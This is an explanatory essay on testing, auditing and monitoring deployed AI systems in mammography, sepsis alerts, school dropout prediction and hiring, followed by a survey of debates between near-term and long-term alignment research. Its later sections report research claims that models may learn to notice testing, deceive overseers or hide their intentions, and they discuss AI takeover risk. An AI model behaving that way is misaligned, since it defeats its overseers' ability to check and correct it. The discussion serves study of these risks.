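The AI group's higher sensitivity was statistically significant and came from invasive cancers, not from cancers that had yet to spread into surrounding tissue, which eases the worry that AI merely finds more harmless growths. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that an earlier analysis found that using AI increased cancer detection by 29% and cut reading workload by 44%.

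Cancers that appear between screenings matter because the last screening may have missed them. They were 12% less common with AI, but the true effect could be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. The rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other, so the difference could be due to chance even in a trial of this size. The researchers had set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% just meets that standard. They did not show that AI reduces deaths from breast cancer, which screening is meant to prevent.

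In an accuracy test on old UK mammograms, Kelly and colleagues estimated that replacing the second reader with AI would save 32% of reading time and find 17.7% more cancers. But the human readings in that simulation came from radiologists who had worked without AI. Only a study of radiologists using the system can show whether they become less careful when the software marks nothing.

In Sweden, chance could assign each woman separately. On a hospital ward, the same nurses would care for patients with and without the infection alert, and might start checking both groups more often. The invented hospital would therefore have to randomise whole wards. Patients on one ward tend to resemble one another, so each adds less information, and the trial needs more of them by a factor of

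1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of patients on the same ward. With 200 patients per ward and a correlation of only 0.01, the trial has to be three times as large.

### Accurate predictions in Wisconsin's schools

When a system has not been tested in a trial, researchers can sometimes use a natural experiment instead. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, used one to study the state's Dropout Early Warning System, which gave schools a risk score for each pupil in the middle grades from 2012 to 2023. The system predicted well, with an AUROC of 0.80. About 97% of pupils labelled low-risk finished high school on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk.

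The system applied the high-risk label when a pupil's predicted chance of graduating, plus a small allowance for error, was below 78.5%. Pupils just above and just below this line were nearly identical, except that only those below it got the label. A jump in graduation rates at the line would therefore reveal the label's effect. From 1,888 pupils close to the line, Perdomo and colleagues estimated that the label raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from a 2-point decrease to an 11.6-point increase. The system may therefore have had no effect or helped considerably. The estimate does not apply to pupils far below the line, who were at the greatest risk.

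There is reason to doubt a large benefit. Liu and colleagues note that schools received no firm instructions on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received. Randomised trials of similar systems elsewhere were also discouraging. In one trial, with 73 schools in three Midwestern states, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but grades and suspensions did not improve.

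Perdomo and colleagues go further and question whether schools need individual scores at all. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and among pupils at the same school, test scores and other personal details added little to the prediction. They argue the state could have targeted help just as well using only facts about schools and districts. Their argument assumes help works equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. If some kinds of help suit only particular pupils, individual information could still be useful.

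Their analysis also found a fault that a subgroup test could have caught. Among pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80%, the predicted chance of graduating was about 35% for White pupils and about 60% for other pupils. A school working down the list from the highest risk would have reached the White pupils first, although both groups needed help equally.

### Whether trials are too slow

The Swedish trial enrolled its first participant in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. It tested version 1.7.0 of a product called Transpara (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*), and a clinic buying Transpara now may get a different version. Trials that count deaths can take even longer. If the infection alert cut inpatient deaths from 2.0% to 1.8%, the invented hospital would need about 73,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance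 of detecting the difference, even if it could randomise patients individually. With 25,000 admissions a year, enrolling that many patients would take almost six years.

*AI as an intervention* acknowledges that full trials are expensive and recommends running a silent trial and an off-policy evaluation first. Off-policy evaluation uses past records to estimate how patients would have fared if doctors had followed the AI. Both steps can weed out poor systems early, but neither can replace a full trial, and few hospitals have the complete records that off-policy evaluation needs.

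Some trials are much quicker. The MetroHealth trial needed only 598 patients with sepsis to show that alerts sped up antibiotics, although faster antibiotics are themselves a proxy for survival. A hospital that cannot start everywhere at once can introduce the alert ward by ward in random order and compare those wards with the ones still waiting.

A trial can still be informative after the software is updated. The Swedish trial tested both a piece of software and a way of working, in which some mammograms get one human reader instead of two. A new version that does at least as well on held-out data, behavioural tests and a silent run will probably keep most of the benefit, though retraining can change a model in ways that ordinary tests do not detect. A new use, such as leaving some mammograms without any human reader, would need a new trial.

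Lack of time is also a poor excuse for many systems. Wisconsin used its warning system for about eleven years. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) describes a review of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Only 2.5% had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness. Published trials may also make AI systems look better than they are. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, found positive main results in 70 of 86 trials, which could be partly because disappointing trials went unpublished.

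The objection is strongest for products like Talenteria's CV screener, which changes about once a month, so no trial of hiring outcomes could finish before the next release. An employer can still save its behavioural tests, run them on every new version and reject any version that fails.

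## Audits and monitoring of systems in use

Tests before release cannot establish how a system will affect people later, so someone has to keep checking it once it is in use. An audit is an examination of the system's record at one point in time, usually by someone outside the team that runs it. Monitoring is continuous, and the people who run or supply the system usually do it.

### One vendor and 1,746 positions

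The company pymetrics sold employers a hiring test that used online games to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each role, a model compared applicants' play with that of at least 50 current employees and gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1. Applicants who scored below 0.5 got no recommendation, and employers probably rejected most of them without a person considering the application. The company tried to remove bias from each model before employers used it.

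Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained the results of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, dated 2018 to 2022. They applied the four-fifths rule, which US regulators use to decide whether a hiring process deserves a closer look. Let s be the share of a group's applicants whom the process selects and n the number of applicants. Group g suffers adverse impact, compared with the most selected group h, if both of these conditions hold:

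s_g / s_h < 0.8

(s_h − s_g) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n_g + 1/n_h) ) ≥ 1.96

Here p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. The first condition picks out large gaps, and the second excludes those that chance could easily produce. Adverse impact can prompt an investigation but does not prove that an employer broke the law.

Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of those from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants. The ratio is 0.90, so the vendor passes, as it does for Asian and Hispanic applicants. The company's researchers had reached the same conclusion from pooled data.

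US guidelines, however, apply the rule to each job separately. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' plain-language summary, uses warehouse and finance jobs to explain why this matters. The numbers here are invented:

| | Warehouse job | Finance job | Both jobs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants recommended | 240 of 300 (80%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 270 of 400 (67.5%) |
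| White applicants recommended | 160 of 200 (80%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 260 of 400 (65%) |
| Black rate divided by white rate | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.04 |

The finance job clearly fails the test, with a value of 3.3 on the second condition. In the pooled data, Black applicants seem to do slightly better than white applicants because more of them applied for the job where most applicants are accepted.

In the real data, 82 of the 772 positions with enough information on race (10.6%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact, and those positions received 14.7% of Asian applicants' applications.

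Testing hundreds of positions will turn up some large gaps by chance. All the figures by position therefore include the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests, so that on average no more than about 5% of the flagged positions (about four of the 82) are false alarms. Without the correction, 136 positions (17.6%) fail for Black applicants. The uncorrected figure may matter just as much in law, since a regulator can investigate a single employer without testing hundreds of others.

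More than 60% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups in the study. Bommasani and colleagues expect that this hides further adverse impact, because positions with too few answers drop out of the analysis. The selection rates could also be too high or too low if people who state their race differ from those who don't. The researchers had no data on job performance, so they could not tell whether the models chose good workers, or whether a less discriminatory model would have chosen equally good ones.

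It is also unclear why models that the company had tried to debias still produced these gaps. One possibility is that job applicants differed from the people in the data the company used for its checks, a problem known as distribution shift.

### Rejection by every employer

Pymetrics reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer, so an applicant rejected by one employer could apply to another and be rejected again by the same model.

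Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. The same was true of 4% of those who applied to ten, though there were only 522 of them. The average rejection rate was 41.8%. If every decision were independent at that rate, about 3% of people would be rejected from all four positions and about one in 6,000 from all ten. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and repeated rejection was still more common than it would be if the decisions were independent.

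They contrast this with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, repeated rejection was about as common as it would be if the companies had decided independently. The researchers conclude that the excess may be specific to having one vendor assess everyone.

The contrast is weaker than it looks because the experimenters designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. A weak candidate would be rejected more often than average even if every employer used a different, perfectly fair test. Without a measure of ability, the study cannot separate this explanation from the effect of a shared vendor.

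The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. In a simulation with more realistic numbers of applications, applicants chose among jobs that people with similar applications had tried. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent.

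The vendor and anyone with access to its data can find this pattern, but an employer that audits its own hiring cannot, because it doesn't know what happened to its applicants elsewhere.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains the rules in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Employers that rely heavily on an automated tool to screen candidates must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two.

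An audit may pool data from several employers and types of job. A vendor could publish a pooled ratio of 0.90 and comply fully, even if one position in ten showed adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to report each position separately. The law also requires no particular action if the ratios are bad, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

Missing data make the published figures still less informative. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits and found that 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. DCWP does not let auditors fill these gaps by inferring race. If x applicants have no recorded race, a group's true selection rate lies between

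selected / (applied + x) and (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 Black applicants and 55% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.91. If another 50 people left the question about race blank, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 33% to 67%, and the ratio from 0.61 to 1.21. By this method, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might be below 0.8. This assumes the extreme case in which everyone with missing data belongs to the same group. If they have the same racial mix as the other applicants, the share falls to 28%.

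Even as published, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Other audits may have had no connection with real applicants, because auditors may use test data when a tool has too short a history. In at least one case, they took the scores from a random number generator.

Few employers publish audits or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audits and 13 notices. The researchers stress that this does not prove the other employers broke the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same model and have different duties, and each judges for itself whether its tool is covered. Employers with bad results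 also have a reason to keep them private, because publishing them could invite a discrimination lawsuit.

New York City's own checks under its AI hiring law were poor. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. City officials had examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law.

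Enforcement may now become stricter. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research division, with algorithmic decisions among its early priorities. The federal standard, however, is becoming less strict. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring. New York would still require audits to include impact ratios, but employers might have less reason to worry about a ratio below 0.8.

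### What to track, and how soon

Yearly audits are too infrequent for a system that can fail overnight, such as the infection alert at the invented hospital. The hospital's staff record every input, score, alert and response, along with the model version, and monitor four kinds of signal.

| Signal | When it arrives | What a change might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as the share of patients with a recent blood count | At once | A broken data link, or a new kind of patient |
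| Scores, such as the share of patients above the threshold | At once | A change in the patients, or faulty inputs |
| Responses, such as how often nurses dismiss an alert | Within a day | Worse alerts, tired nurses or blind trust |
| Outcomes, as judged by two doctors from the full record | After some weeks | A less accurate model |

The usual way to detect drift, meaning a gradual change in the data or the results, is to compare recent figures with those from a reference period. Banks have long used the population stability index for this. It divides the scores into bands and adds up

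(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

over all the bands. By convention, a total below 0.1 means that nothing important has changed.

Suppose 70% of patients used to score below 0.03, 18.5% between 0.03 and the alert threshold of 0.1, and 11.5% above the threshold, and these shares then change to 60%, 20% and 20%. The index is only 0.06, even though nurses now get 74% more alerts. A general index is useful for watching hundreds of inputs at once, but the hospital also has to directly track the few quantities that affect its staff.

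A running total can pick up a slow rise that no single week makes obvious. Each week the hospital takes the percentage of patients with an alert, subtracts 13 (slightly more than the usual 11.5), and adds the result to the total, which never goes below zero. Weeks with 14%, 15%, 14% and 16% give totals of 1, 3, 4 and 7. If the hospital investigates any total above 5, it starts investigating in the fourth week. Its written rule, which pauses the system when the percentage of patients with an alert doubles, would not yet apply.

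Monitoring should track how often and how quickly nurses dismiss alerts. Roughly five alerts in six are false, so nurses who examine the patients should dismiss most of them. If dismissals become rare, the nurses may be passing alerts on to doctors without checking. Nurses who dismiss nearly all alerts within seconds have probably stopped checking too.

### When outcomes arrive late

Inputs and scores alone cannot show whether the predictions are still right. If a new strain of bacteria causes infections without fever, the model may miss them, but the hospital's average temperature will hardly change because only about 3% of patients have an infection. A new ward, on the other hand, can change the inputs a lot without making the model less accurate.

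Patient outcomes show whether the model's sensitivity has fallen, but only after months of data. With 25,000 admissions a year, the hospital has about 62 infected patients a month. An estimate of sensitivity from one month's data has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so a fall from 60% to 50% could easily be mistaken for chance variation. Six months of data reduce the margin to 5 points.

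The doctors also have to look for missed infections among patients who had no alert. If they review 500 such patients chosen at random, they should expect to find about seven infections. Reviewing only flagged patients would take much less work, but it would measure only false alarms, not sensitivity. Early treatment also distorts the results by preventing infections that the alert correctly predicted.

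A practical compromise is to use the fast signals to decide when to collect the slow ones. When the running total passes its limit, two doctors review a sample of that week's patients without waiting for the regular check. This is harder for employers, because they may need a year to learn how well a new employee works.

### Recalibration, retraining or withdrawal

Before changing the model, the hospital should rule out a fault in the data, such as the new file format that caused errors in the Toronto kidney model.

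If the model still ranks patients well but its probabilities are wrong, recalibration is enough. Developers keep the model and convert each score p into a new one, p′, with

ln( p′ / (1 − p′) ) = a + b · ln( p / (1 − p) )

Developers estimate only two numbers, *a* and *b*, so a few hundred patients with known outcomes may be enough if they include a reasonable number of infections. Changing *a* alone multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, which corrects for a new base rate. Sometimes developers only need to move the threshold, as with Google's mammography system.

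A model that no longer ranks patients well needs retraining. Retraining takes far more data and produces a new model that may have new faults, so the behavioural tests and silent running have to start again. The old version can stay in use in the meantime if it still does more good than harm.

Otherwise the hospital should withdraw the system, at least temporarily, even if nobody yet knows the cause, as when Michigan paused its sepsis alerts. A system should also be withdrawn if it predicts a bad target that nobody can replace. Monitoring will not reveal that the target is bad if it measures outcomes by the same proxy, such as medical costs for the care-management algorithm.

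### Incident reports and recalls

Monthly averages can hide a rare but serious harm that someone on the ward notices immediately. A useful incident report includes the model's version, inputs and score, and what staff did next, so that developers can rerun the case.

US manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their medical devices may have caused or contributed to, and about malfunctions that could do so if they happened again. This works better for broken pumps than for poor predictions, which are harder to notice. If the infection alert fails to go off and a patient dies, staff may attribute the death to the disease and never suspect the software. A rejected job applicant usually has even less evidence of an error to report.

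Recalls give some idea of how often manufacturers find faults. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, linked 60 of 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA to 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. A recall does not always take a device out of use, since a software update may correct the fault.

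About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that testing before release missed faults that soon became obvious. But many of the devices were new, and any recall of a device that has been on sale for only a year is an early one, so the percentage will probably fall as the devices age. The absence of a recall is weak evidence that a device works, because a gradual loss of accuracy may never be reported.

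### Planned changes to medical devices

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This discourages retraining, even when a model is getting worse. Under a law passed in 2022, manufacturers can instead ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. According to the agency's final guidance, issued in December 2024, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits.

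If the infection alert were such a device, its plan might allow developers to retrain it each year on the hospital's latest records. They would test the new version on patients whose records were not used in training, and could release it without another review if it caught at least 60% of infections overall and at least 50% on each ward. They would not release a version that failed. The plan would not cover extending the alert to children.

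Such a plan detects a bad update if the tests are good, but it would not by itself detect the decline of a model that nobody updates. Plans are voluntary and cover only devices that go through FDA review. The agency authorised its first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis in 2024, six years after Epic released its model to hospitals.

### The EU's high-risk duties

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes tools for hiring, education and credit, to collect and analyse data on performance for as long as a system is in use. Providers must also report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, normally within 15 days. The systems must keep automatic logs. Organisations that use the systems must keep these logs for at least six months, assign competent people to oversee the systems and suspend use if they find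 a serious risk.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for employment, education, credit and law enforcement systems to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms the new date. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is 2028.

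Continuous monitoring should catch a gradual decline that New York's yearly audit would miss. But the Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule and does not require providers to analyse each position separately, so a provider that pools its data could overlook the same disparities that pymetrics did. Missing data may be less of an obstacle than in New York, because the amendments widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

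Repeated rejection of the same applicant by different employers could still go unnoticed. Each employer would monitor its own use of a hiring tool. The vendor would have the records of people who applied to several employers, but the Act does not specifically require the vendor to compare those records.

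## How near-term and long-term alignment work differ

Alignment means getting an AI system to do, or try to do, what its designers want. Near-term alignment work concerns the behaviour of systems in use now. Long-term alignment work aims to keep much more capable future systems from acting against human intentions. The term is more common among researchers who worry about these future systems, and people who audit hiring tools or recalibrate sepsis alerts seldom use it for their work.

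Whether alignment means that a system does what its designers want, or only that it tries to, affects which failures count as misalignment. Epic's first sepsis model missed two-thirds of the cases at Michigan, so it did not do what its designers wanted. But it is a logistic regression, which does not try to do anything, so the narrower "try to do" definition would class it as a poor model rather than a misaligned one.

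Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, accept that researchers have different priorities but argue that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" describe those priorities badly. Some writers call a problem near-term because society faces it today, others because it involves today's kind of AI, and others because we understand it well. A 2017 career guide defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI has to be, so an issue could be both or neither.

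This looseness leads people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the two sides really disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet.

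### Four dimensions

Prunkl and Whittlestone replace the distinction with four dimensions, each a matter of degree. The table applies these dimensions to two projects. One repairs a hospital's sepsis alert, and the other trains language models to be honest, which means reporting what their information supports even when a false answer would please the user more.

| Dimension | Repairing a sepsis alert | Training honest models |
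|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: how advanced is the AI? | A simple model in use today | Today's models, often with far more advanced ones in mind |
| Impacts: how soon do the effects come? | Within hours for each patient | From today's users to the distant future |
| Certainty: how well do we understand the problem? | Fairly well, since staff can count missed cases | Well for false answers today, poorly for deception by superhuman systems |
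| Extremity: how large is the harm? | Grave for a patient, limited for society | From a misled user to humanity losing control |

The sepsis project fits the near-term label on every row, but the honesty project fits neither label. Two people could run the same experiments on it while one thinks about voters and the other about human extinction.

Other work is near-term in one respect and long-term in another. For example, if many employers used the same hiring test for decades, a simple current model could keep some people out of work for most of their lives. Prunkl and Whittlestone mostly study such lasting effects of present technology, which they think researchers have neglected because of the labels "near-term" and "long-term".

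"Near-term" can refer to capabilities or to impacts. Certainty and extremity are better understood as reasons for choosing a problem, and they conflict because the largest possible harms are usually the most speculative. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Funders who concentrate on extreme risks reply that the high stakes justify some speculation. People's moral priorities also differ, so someone who wants to help the worst-off first may choose to work on unfair benefit systems whatever they expect of future AI.

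### Christiano and Casper

Paul Christiano, who invented a widely used method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, argued in 2022 that alignment is a technical problem, distinct from its present applications. A developer who had solved it could build either a prudish chatbot or a frank one. Christiano thought that developers, customers and legislators should make that choice, and that alignment researchers need not take sides. His main reason for working on the problem was the risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction, which he put at 10–20%.

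He feared that companies would use alignment techniques to make their products bland and that irritated users would then turn against alignment itself. But he did not want to ignore current systems. They often do things their designers did not intend, so researchers can use them to test techniques that may later help prevent an AI takeover.

The researcher Stephen Casper replied that long-term researchers should put much more weight on that last point. He gave three reasons:

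- Present harms matter in themselves, as poverty and disease do.
- Solving them would probably produce tools and laws that help later. Safe self-driving cars would require better ways to detect unfamiliar situations, for example, and rules against discriminatory AI would create legal hurdles that could also stop more dangerous systems.
- People who work on present harms should be allies. Casper thought their irritation at being dismissed was a much bigger threat to alignment's reputation than bland chatbots.

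Christiano agreed that some near-term applications could plausibly be top priorities for people who want to do good, and that researchers can learn from those who work on them. He objected only to confusion about the purpose of his own research. His team was studying how to detect when a model reaches an answer through an abnormal internal process, which might reveal that it is deceiving its users. The project would seem strange as a way to prevent car crashes, since car makers have more pressing problems and can check a car's perceptions against the road. He also expected the rules needed for catastrophic risks to differ greatly from rules on discrimination.

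They still disagreed about how far technical lessons carry over from present systems to later ones. Casper's first reason holds either way, because a hospital that repairs its sepsis alert helps its patients even if nobody learns anything about superhuman AI.

### Does alignment research assume that AI works?

Also in 2022, Raji and colleagues objected more sharply in their study of AI products that do not work. They called fears of losing control of a highly intelligent system "extremely premature" and grouped them with what the historian Lee Vinsel calls "wishful worries", which can come true only if the technology works as advertised. They argued that alignment research treats choosing the right objective as the only difficulty left because it assumes the industry can make AI carry out any clearly stated one, which the makers of Michigan's fraud detector were far from being able to do.

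The objection fits scenarios in which engineers give a powerful machine a badly chosen goal and it pursues that goal literally, but it fits other long-term work poorly. Researchers who study goal misgeneralisation worry that a system will learn a goal its designers never stated, much as the network in the star and moon experiment learned locations instead of shapes. They fear that developers will still be unable to make AI carry out a stated objective when the systems are powerful.

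### How broad AI safety should be

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) want to remove the boundary between the two kinds of work. They would count a research project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, whether biased decisions or the end of civilisation. They reject definitions that reserve the term for catastrophes caused by future systems. They also reject treating the field as a branch of safety engineering, because that would leave out philosophy and much work on regulation. The choice of definition influences which projects get money and which experts governments consult.

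They first argue that the narrow definition does not match what safety researchers do. Most technical work consists of experiments on existing models, and many methods have no special link to catastrophe. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training text contained both. They also argue that restricting the field to catastrophes would exclude other projects regardless of how much harm those projects might prevent. Companies could also use the narrow definition to talk about safety while resisting rules on their current products.

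One worry is that work on catastrophes would suffer in a broader field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that this work would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented the most harm, which they doubt.

The argument depends heavily on that suspicion. Suppose a project would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people by a millionth of its present level. If the risk is 10%, the project saves 800 lives on average. If the risk is 0.01%, it saves less than one. A better sepsis alert that saved 50 lives would save far fewer than the project in the first case and far more in the second. People can therefore accept the broad definition and still disagree completely about what to fund. The argument also assumes that a broad field would choose projects on their merits, which fields do not always do.

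Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of research. They searched two databases in November 2023, followed up references from 11 influential papers, and sorted the resulting 383 papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly. They conclude that safety research has always been broader than its public image and that tying it to extinction puts off people who would otherwise help, though they do not want work on existential risk to stop.

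The review's method made a broad result likely. Its search terms included any word beginning with "robust". Statisticians use such words constantly, so the search was bound to return many papers about noisy data. The review also left out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. However, it also excluded papers that apply only to one narrow field, which would have ruled out most studies of sepsis alerts. The 383 papers show that a large body of safety research has little to do with extinction, but they are a poor guide to its share of the field.

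### When progress on one aim hinders another

A wider definition does not guarantee that everyone's work fits together. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), distinguish three ideals that people call alignment:

- Task reliability: the system does what its developers want.
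- Social judiciousness: the system, in the setting where people use it, does not create or worsen harmful trends in society.
- Takeover avoidance: the system does not pursue harmful effects in the world.

A recommendation system that maximises clicks may meet the first ideal perfectly and fail the second by getting people addicted. Work against present harms can also make a takeover easier. Reducing language models' false statements is good for users. But if developers do it by giving a model a more accurate picture of the world, including its own situation, the model may also become better at noticing when someone is testing it and deceiving its overseers. Similarly, if developers penalise a model for showing objectionable reasoning, it may look better to users while learning to hide its intentions.

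Jha and colleagues acknowledge that some projects serve more than one ideal. Filtering a model's training data, for example, may help both to reduce social harms and to prevent a takeover, with little loss of reliability. They do not estimate how often the ideals conflict in practice, and they say future experiments should test how reducing false statements affects a model's ability to deceive. Their examples of conflict with takeover avoidance also concern general-purpose models, whereas task-specific work such as recalibrating a sepsis alert does not help any AI system to scheme.

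They also argue that hardly anyone wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give it low priority must mostly think it unlikely. To that extent, the two sides disagree about facts, and evidence could change their minds.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far the AI safety and AI ethics communities have separated. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They classified papers with only safety terms as safety, those with only ethics terms as ethics, and any others as mixed. They classified authors in the same way, based on their papers.

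The main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. For safety researchers alone the figure was 73.5%, and for ethics researchers 68.2%. These percentages need some unpacking, because 51% of the authors in the network were mixed and belonged to neither camp. The three figures agree exactly if every collaboration counted was within safety, within ethics or between the two. If s and e are the shares for safety and ethics, then for every collaboration across the divide there were s/(1 − s) = 2.77 within safety and e/(1 − e) = 2.14 within ethics, and

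(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

The calculation therefore seems to have left out the mixed authors or assigned them to a camp. If it left them out, 83.1% describes only people who keep to one vocabulary and excludes those most likely to work across the divide. The separation among the rest is still real, because about 51% of these collaborations would have stayed within one camp if they had chosen partners without regard to camp.

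The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains linking the two camps, which is only slightly above the 53% the researchers found when they shuffled the labels at random. The table shows how many pairs of authors a chain of at most five collaborations could connect.

| Pair of authors | Connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Both in safety | 23.6% |
| Both in ethics | 15.0% |
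| One in each | 16.9% |

With shuffled labels, 21.5% of the pairs of one ethics researcher and one safety researcher would have been connected, so there is some distance between the two groups. But ethics researchers were slightly easier to connect to safety researchers than to one another.

Sorting papers by keyword also has limits that later calculations cannot remove. In a check on 225 papers, the keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but also roughly half of the unrelated ones. The language model could remove most of the unrelated papers, but the labels still came from the keywords. "Distributional shift" is a safety term and "AI in healthcare" is an ethics term, so a study of why a sepsis alert fails at a new hospital could count as safety, ethics or mixed, depending on its wording. The safety and ethics camps are therefore not the same as long-term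 and near-term work.

The method can show which vocabularies appear together and who writes with whom, but not what motivates the authors or whether they read each other's papers. Jha and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a study of citations, but they are right that it cannot show whether the two camps' aims conflict. They therefore think Roytburg and Miller's proposals for uniting the fields, such as shared benchmarks and joint conference tracks, are premature.

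### The distraction argument

Critics of long-term work often say it diverts attention from people AI is already harming. In 2016 the researcher Kate Crawford called worries about existential risk "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Roytburg and Miller describe a fuller version of this argument, in which money, talent and attention are limited, and using them on unlikely disasters delays justice for the marginalised groups that current systems harm most.

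Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were also more concerned about present harms than about existential risk.

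This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, since the participants read a few headlines and answered straight away. It does not test the claim about money and talent. A grant for research on deceptive AI cannot also pay for an audit of a welfare algorithm, but whether the audit lost out depends on where the money would otherwise have gone, which nobody has measured. Roytburg and Miller counted almost the same number of ethics papers (2,959) as safety papers (2,874), so long-term concerns have not crowded ethics out of these conferences, though there might have been more ethics papers without those concerns.

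The argument also leaves open whether the long-term risk is real. If a takeover were likely within a few years, work to prevent it would be urgent even if it took money from other causes.

### A warning and a reply in November 2026

Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is quite likely. On 9 November 2026 he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying that the risk of one within three years was high. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and a person who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one who tried to stop the US military. He puts the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

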